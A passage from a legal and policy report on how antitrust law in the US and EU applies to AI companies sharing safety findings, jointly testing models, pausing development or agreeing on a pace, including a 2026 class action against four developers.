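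Even after notification, the government can sue, customers can recover their losses and a court can shut the venture down. Partners lose the act's protection if they divide markets or exchange information about prices, costs or sales that the venture does not reasonably need. Felstead notes that the act also excludes agreements that restrict output.

For innovation races, the act's most important exclusion covers clauses that stop members from doing other research. The act protects such a clause only if it is reasonably necessary to prevent a member from misusing confidential information or the venture's results. If a clause falls outside the act, the partners would have to defend it under ordinary antitrust law and risk triple damages, though it is not automatically illegal.

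### The European exemption for joint research

The European Commission's block exemption for research agreements makes an agreement that meets its conditions lawful without individual approval. The current version took effect in July 2023 and runs until June 2035. It covers research that companies do together or that one pays another to do. It can also cover joint production and sales based on the results, for seven years after the product first goes on sale.

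To qualify for the block exemption, partners that already compete must have a combined share of no more than 25% of the relevant markets when they sign. Two firms with shares of 15% and 12% would exceed the limit. Their agreement could still be legal, but they would have to show that it satisfied Article 101 without the exemption. All the partners must also have full access to the final results, so that none needs another's permission to use them.

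Some terms, including price fixing and most limits on output, disqualify the whole agreement from Europe's exemption. The partners also cannot prevent each other from doing research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the joint work is over. They may agree to do no separate research in that field while the project lasts, though the American statute mostly does not protect this kind of restriction.

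The market-share limit works poorly for rivals racing to create something new. Laboratories with no product on sale have no market share, and the exemption treats two laboratories as competitors only if at least one already sells something the invention would replace. The exemption could therefore cover a joint project between the only two firms in a race, even if the project greatly delayed the invention, as the joint plan did in the illustrative race.

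The Commission tried to close this gap in its 2022 draft. Rivals in innovation would have qualified for the exemption only if at least three comparable research efforts remained outside their agreement. Companies objected that they often could not know what others were working on in secret, and the Commission dropped the requirement. It can instead withdraw the exemption from an agreement that substantially restricts competition in innovation. Companies therefore don't have to count competing research efforts at the start, but the partners may have closed one of their laboratories by the time the Commission acts.

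### The American smog case

In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution-control equipment for cars. The companies had presented their work as a joint effort against smog, and in 1955 they had agreed to license their pollution-control patents to each other without royalties.

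According to the complaint, they also agreed on when to install the equipment. In early 1964, they allegedly agreed to tell California officials that exhaust controls would not be feasible before the 1967 models. California then approved four devices from outside suppliers, and state law therefore required controls on 1966 models. The carmakers fitted their own systems in time.

The companies had an unusual reason to avoid winning this race. If one of them showed that a device was practical, regulators might then require one on every car, and buyers would pay little for it because most of the benefit of cleaner exhaust went to other people. Each company therefore gained if none of them succeeded. The royalty-free licences also meant that an inventor could not charge its rivals. Katz found that this kind of agreement lowers innovation however many firms take part.

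The parties settled in September 1969, before trial. The companies admitted nothing, and no court decided whether the alleged agreements existed. The settlement barred them from agreeing on installation dates and required them to license the patents covered by their agreement to anyone, royalty-free. They could still exchange basic research, but not confidential information about applied research or the development of devices. This distinction makes some economic sense, because basic results usually reach rivals anyway, while an unfinished device gives a company its lead.

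### The European emissions case

On 8 July 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had illegally limited competition in cleaning the exhaust of diesel cars between June 2009 and October 2014. Their systems injected a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down harmful nitrogen oxides. A car that used more of the fluid could clean its exhaust better but needed a larger tank or more frequent refills.

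The carmakers discussed the technology at regular meetings. The Commission did not object when they agreed on a standard opening for the tank, discussed quality standards for the fluid or jointly developed a software platform to control the dose. Each company could use those results to clean its exhaust as thoroughly as it liked.

The carmakers broke antitrust law by agreeing on tank sizes, how far a car should travel between refills and its average fluid use, and by exchanging confidential information on these points. As a result, each knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required. The Commission did not find that the cars broke emission limits, and the case was separate from Volkswagen's use of software to cheat in emissions tests.

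Volkswagen had to pay about €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the agreement. All three admitted their part and settled. Because the Commission had never before banned an agreement only for restricting technical development, with no price fixing or market sharing, it reduced the fines by 20%. Companies can expect less leniency now that there is a precedent.

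### Can a safety purpose justify a restriction?

In both car cases, the companies allegedly held back equipment that would have protected the public. An agreement that makes a product safer is harder to judge. The leading American decision is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), about an ethics rule that barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, endangering the public.

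The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether it was true. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that under the rule of reason courts consider only how an agreement affects competition, and that the society's argument was "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He added that Congress had assumed competition was good for buyers, and that anyone who thought an industry was an exception should ask Congress to change the law.

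The Court has kept to this position. In 1990, it ruled that a boycott by lawyers who wanted higher pay for defending poor clients was illegal, even though better pay might have improved the defence. In 2021, it rejected the argument that college sports deserved an exception because their rules served important social aims.

Justice Harry Blackmun agreed that the engineers' rule was illegal, but he thought some professional rules might deserve to be upheld even if they reduced competition. The law professor Peter Hammer argued in 2000 that courts should accept a restriction that corrects a market failure and leaves society better off overall. The illustrative race supports his argument, because a little harm from haste could make the joint plan better for society. If that harm fell on people who never bought the product, a court following Stevens could not count it.

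The opposing argument is mostly about who should weigh lost competition against safety. Antitrust judges have no special knowledge of engineering or disease, and the companies asking to slow down may profit from doing so. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of unnamed antitrust experts, one contributor wrote that the 1978 decision arguably rules out balancing the two, and feared that accepting safety as a justification would invite many other social and political ones. Another pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that harmed competition.

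In a 1988 Supreme Court case, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential fire safety code, so they recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against allowing it. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Court refused to treat this as lobbying protected from antitrust law, but it recognised that safety standards can benefit competition if experts set them through a process that prevents interested companies from controlling the result.

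Safety can therefore still matter under the rule of reason if the companies can describe it as a benefit to competition. Buyers who cannot tell a dangerous product from a safe one may avoid both, so a common test could increase sales. In 1999, the Court found a similar argument plausible and asked for a fuller analysis of California dentists' limits on advertising. The argument works best for tests and published standards. It is much weaker for an agreement to stop work, which leaves buyers with less choice, and it does not cover harm to third parties.

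European law is more permissive. In 2000, the Commission exempted an agreement by makers of most of the washing machines sold in Europe to stop selling the least efficient models. The agreement removed cheap machines from the market, but buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months. The Commission also estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost. Because the buyers themselves gained, the decision does not show that benefits to outsiders would have been enough on their own. The Commission's 2023 guidelines count wider benefits only if the affected buyers are largely among the people who receive them.

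### American guidance since 2024

Until December 2024, American companies could consult guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the FTC and the Justice Department published in 2000. As Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains, the agencies normally left a collaboration alone if it and its members together had no more than 20% of each affected market. They normally did not object to a research collaboration if at least three other independent research efforts remained. The European Commission later considered the same threshold but dropped it.

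The agencies then withdrew the guidelines without replacing them. They said later court decisions and better analytical methods had made them outdated, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented. The withdrawal did not change the law, but companies lost a public statement of which projects were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

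The Justice Department (2026) and the FTC opened a public inquiry into new guidance on 23 February. The International Center for Law & Economics suggested to the agencies a 25% limit for research projects, which would match the European figure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still in progress in July. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the unsigned newsletter aicentral, reported after the comment period closed that the agencies had issued no replacement. Most of the experts who answered the Chamber's November survey opposed a special exemption for AI safety, but many still wanted guidance.

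Companies can still rely on a 2014 policy statement about sharing information on cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covers technical information, such as the signs of an attack and ways to stop one. The statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate output or release dates. In September 2026, the US administration was considering whether to update it for threats from AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

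A company with a specific plan can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The department relaunched these letters on 8 July 2026, having issued none since the Biden administration began in 2021. Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026) counts more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, usually issued within three to six months of a request. Staff shortages may make the wait longer now. The company must hand over all relevant data, and the department may decline to answer.

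A favourable letter does not stop customers or competitors from suing, and it does not bind a court. The department can also withdraw it later. On 5 August, four weeks after the relaunch, it withdrew a 1987 letter that had cleared Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote their shares. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, treat the relaunch and the withdrawal together as a lesson in how far such a letter can be relied on.

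The Justice Department explained that the firm had moved into consulting work that the letter did not cover, and that the firm and one competitor now controlled more than 90% of their market. A company that keeps to the plan it described should be safer than this example suggests. But research plans change as results come in, so a letter about a joint research project could become outdated much faster than one about voting advice.

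## Could AI companies lawfully merge their efforts or agree to slow down?

AI companies run little antitrust risk when they pause alone, and usually little when they share safety findings or test each other's models. A pacing agreement, in which developers agree to limit how fast they advance their models' capabilities, is far riskier. The riskiest plan may be the one in OpenAI's charter, in which a leading developer stops competing with a rival and helps it.

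### Pausing alone

A company that pauses for its own reasons doesn't break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, even if its rivals then do the same. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that American courts have refused to treat such parallel behaviour as an agreement. A breach of EU competition law also requires some coordination, though a looser understanding between companies can be enough.

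A plaintiff's best argument would be that one company paused in return for another's pause. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A statement like that can look like an offer. In 2006, the FTC charged Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, with using a call with stock analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled. The FTC relied on the FTC Act, which can cover an invitation that nobody accepts, but private plaintiffs can't sue under that law.

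A company lowers its legal risk by recording its own reasons for a pause and not making the pause depend on what rivals do. But this makes the pause less useful. Felstead argues that one company's pause would accomplish little, and Anthropic said it would mainly change which company was ahead. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months, but no laboratory did.

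### Sharing safety findings

Courts would normally judge an exchange of safety findings under the rule of reason. The companies could argue that customers get safer products and that nobody has agreed to sell less. But a safety finding can reveal commercial plans. A rival warned that an unreleased model can break into secure networks also learns how advanced the model is, and perhaps when it will go on sale.

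Companies that share information can reduce the antitrust risk by leaving out prices and release dates or by using an intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. In 2015, Congress passed a temporary law exempting exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks from antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* describes a draft bill that would create a similar exemption for information about serious risks from advanced AI.

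### Testing each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Courts would normally judge joint testing under the rule of reason, and the American cooperative research statute can guarantee that treatment. The guarantee covers only companies that make or carry out a contract, so an informal arrangement might not qualify.

Joint testing can be justified because a rival may find dangers the developer missed. It is harder to justify when the models are unreleased, or when the leading companies design a test that smaller developers cannot afford to take. Companies can reduce both problems by publishing the test, opening it to everyone and letting each developer decide what to do about a bad result.

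Independent evaluators can also keep product plans from rivals, provided they don't pass information between the companies they inspect. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Publishing that estimate is safer than giving it privately to one rival, since rivals would value it.

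### Agreeing on a pace

In 2023, the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a pausing scheme in which testers check each leading model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models, and the other developers pause similar work. They all resume once their safeguards meet a set standard. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* compares the scheme's four versions under American law.

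| Version | Why a company pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | It chooses to, perhaps under public pressure | Low |
| Mutual auditor | Its own contract with a shared auditor requires it | Substantial, with some argument for the rule of reason |
| Pausing agreement | Its contract with the other developers requires it | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation requires it | None from obeying the law |

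A shared auditor removes the direct contract between rivals, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. More broadly, Felstead points out that a pause needs firm commitments, notice to the other companies, verification and consequences for cheating, and that each of these helps a plaintiff prove an agreement exists.

The developers' best argument against the per se rule is that courts have little experience with such agreements. A weaker argument is that courts have allowed competitors to restrict themselves when the product could not exist otherwise, as when sports teams agree on the rules of a game, since AI companies already sell their products without a pact. The Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* makes it hard to argue that competition itself is too dangerous. Even under the rule of reason, a court might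 count safety as a benefit only if it made AI more attractive to customers.

Holland & Knight distinguishes between companies agreeing to slow down together and companies jointly funding safety research while each sets its own timetable. Joint funding is much easier to defend. An agreement to slow down would do less harm to competition if it applied only after a specified test result and for a short time, though a court could still find it illegal per se.

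In Europe, the developers would start from a worse position, because Article 101 expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development, and the Commission has already fined carmakers for making one. They could seek an exemption, which requires that affected buyers share in the benefit. A pacing agreement fits that rule better than many environmental agreements do, because a catastrophe would hurt AI customers along with everyone else. The developers would still have to prove that the danger was real, that separate precautions would not be enough and that they continued to compete in other important ways.

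### Stopping to help or join a rival

OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing with a rival without violating Section 1, but its charter also promises to assist that rival. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* argues that the rival would presumably have to consent to the help, which could turn the whole arrangement into an agreement to restrict output.

In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), the Supreme Court held that an agreement between two companies selling courses for Georgia's bar exam was illegal on its face. One company had agreed to leave the state and license its materials and brand to the other for a share of the revenue, and the price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400.

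OpenAI could reply that it was acting for safety and that other strong developers remained, but a court would weigh these points only under the rule of reason. For that rule to apply, OpenAI would have to show that it and its rival were building a real joint project, with shared researchers or computing power, and that the promise to stop competing was reasonably necessary to the project. A plaintiff would ask why OpenAI could not help with safety while still competing.

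The safest course would be for OpenAI to leave the race for its own reasons and later offer spare computing power or safety research to any qualified developer on the same terms. The charter fits this poorly, because in it OpenAI makes a single promise to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it, and leaves the details to agreements with that rival.

If OpenAI instead merged with the rival, merger law would apply, and the authorities would ask whether the deal might substantially reduce competition. A full merger could therefore be considered more fully than a promise to stop and assist, even though both would remove a competitor. The companies might improve their chances of approval by licensing some of their models to other developers. But regulators could probably find evidence that the two had sped up in response to each other, as they found with the heart valve makers.

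Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, are more optimistic about EU law. They conclude that cooperation between AI companies, including under OpenAI's clause, should not raise serious concerns if they structure it carefully. They suggest that companies either design an arrangement that does not restrict competition or show that the benefits of a restrictive one earn it an exemption. They caution that an arrangement must satisfy the rules on mergers and dominant companies as well as Article 101. But their article appeared in spring 2021, shortly before the Commission's decision against the carmakers.

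### From a July statement to a public plan

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* describes the companies themselves as signatories. The difference could matter in court because employees who sign an open letter do not usually commit their employers to anything.

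On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whatever others did. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to, for example, how much computing power they use in training or how far they let AI improve AI. International coordination, including with China, would come last.

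Amodei recognised that antitrust law might forbid parts of the second step. He wrote that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported him the same day.

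Two days later, Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work". The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Altman and Amodei may have disagreed less than they seemed to, since companies can begin discussing safety under existing law even if they lack permission to agree on a pace.

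### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order, and hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and contains no internal documents. The plaintiffs say that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*,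 they argue that competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous. This argument closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

Companies can make an illegal agreement in public, so the lack of secret messages does not defeat the case. The companies' best defence is that they made no agreement. Their public statements supported slowing down in general, but did not settle how much each company would slow down or when. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to state facts that suggest an agreement, because similar behaviour may come from separate decisions. The several weeks of private talks probably help the plaintiffs more than the public replies do, but the plaintiffs so far know little about what the companies discussed.

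The plaintiffs also cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was risky. This is weak evidence, since careful companies also ask about plans that turn out to be legal. If courts accepted the argument, companies would have a reason to stop asking.

The companies may also cite their right to lobby. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs say they do not object to such requests, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This defence would cover Amodei's request for a waiver but not a private agreement to slow down while waiting for one.

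The subscribers must also prove a loss. Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month and a pact makes their subscriptions worth 5% less for six months. They lose $60 million, which triples to $180 million. The 5% would be hard to prove, because nobody can observe the products the companies would have released without the pact. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, points out that the company released new models on 22 September and 9 November. The plaintiffs could answer that faster competition would have made those models better.

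The rulings reported so far concern procedure. SpaceXAI asked to be separated from the case and tried to invoke arbitration, a private alternative to court. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported the plaintiffs' objections on 27 October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants. That decision does not show whether the companies had an agreement, and the court does not appear to have ruled on dismissing the case by early December.

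### Do the companies need a waiver?

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. According to the Indian Express, he was concerned that regulation would create barriers to new competitors while the exemption let established companies cooperate. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

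These objections could apply even if Anthropic is acting in good faith, because a rule that a company supports for good reasons can still protect it from competition. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas the debate over AI is public and people are already wary of the industry. But smaller developers might still be unable to afford to comply with the rules that result from a public debate.

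Other officials think existing law is flexible enough. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any leading laboratory with a specific concern. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division before Woodward, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

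They are probably right about sharing information about threats and testing models, but that does not settle whether companies may lawfully agree to slow down. Kanter himself distinguishes legitimate safety work from an exemption that could protect a cartel. Felstead thinks a company's lawyers might advise against a coordinated pause even if it had a reasonable chance of surviving in court, because the company would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

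A waiver from the Justice Department or the FTC would not remove that risk. The agencies can promise not to sue, but they cannot create a new exemption, and customers and state attorneys general could still sue. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known about and tacitly approved their scheme, because the companies had not obtained approval in the way Congress required.

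The Defense Production Act of 1950 may offer a narrower route. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help national defence, and gives companies that follow them a legal defence if they are sued under antitrust law. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies for the pandemic. But the act is mainly meant to increase supply, so using it to slow research would probably be challenged in court.

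Felstead wants new agency guidance to explain when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason. He considers legislation the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. Congress could require developers to stop at specified danger levels, which would leave the decision to pause to the government. Alternatively, it could exempt temporary pausing agreements from antitrust law, subject to public review, and let competitors choose when to pause.

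### The White House accord and the November statements

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Companies can follow these terms without agreeing on how fast to work, so the accord raises less antitrust risk than Amodei's second step. However, the president's signature does not exempt a broader agreement from antitrust law.

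By 30 November, Amodei had turned from waivers to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that the law require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit both the use of AI to improve itself and the overall pace of development. One limit would make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build its successors. Amodei also proposed that a regulator block the training or release of models that reached certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. If Congress passed such rules, companies could slow down together without making an agreement.

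Anthropic also took steps alone. Besides delaying its next main training run by at least six weeks, it said it would wait 14 days before using a new leading model for research that makes future models more capable, and it was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work. These steps don't violate Section 1 if Anthropic decided on them independently. If OpenAI adopted the same 14-day wait after discussing it with Anthropic, a plaintiff would have a much stronger case.

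*Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original training date or the delay. Anthropic had told investors in October, before its shares went on sale, about a delay of more than a month. That disclosure makes the delay more believable because false statements to investors carry legal penalties, but Anthropic still decides when its safeguards are good enough. Other critics want stricter standards, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the level of safety Anthropic is aiming for woefully inadequate.

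In a statement the same day, OpenAI called for common safety rules but, according to UA.News, did not explain what role government would play or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. Government's role matters legally because companies can lawfully follow rules that governments set, but the same limits could be a pacing agreement if rivals agreed on them privately. OpenAI's plan to publish a measure of its progress would inform customers as well as competitors, but it would also help each company check whether the others were slowing down.

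### Developers outside the pact

An agreement among American companies would not bind developers elsewhere. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead is nine months and the Americans agree to work at half speed, Chinese developers working at full speed would catch up in 18 months. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depended partly on copying American advances, because they would have less to copy.

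Amodei wants to keep restricting exports to China, including advanced chips, to preserve the lead, while also seeking international coordination. China Daily, a state newspaper, replied that a global safety framework without China is "not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese companies have little reason to join a pact that its supporters also present as a way to keep them behind. Even if they joined, the Americans would need to verify that they had slowed down, which would probably require the governments to cooperate.

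Open-weight models create a further gap in a pact, because their developers publish them for anyone to download and modify. Signatories cannot recall the copies, and non-signatories can continue improving them. Customers who want faster progress could also switch to these models, which would make the signatories less willing to keep waiting.

A pact between AI companies is easier to defend in court if strong rivals stay outside it, because customers can still go elsewhere, but those rivals also make the pact less effective at reducing danger. If the companies brought in every serious rival, they would remove the competition that might have made the agreement lawful under the rule of reason or Article 101. An American exemption would not protect them in Europe. Hua and Belfield note that EU competition law can reach any company with activities or customers in the EU, with fines of up to 10%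 of worldwide turnover.
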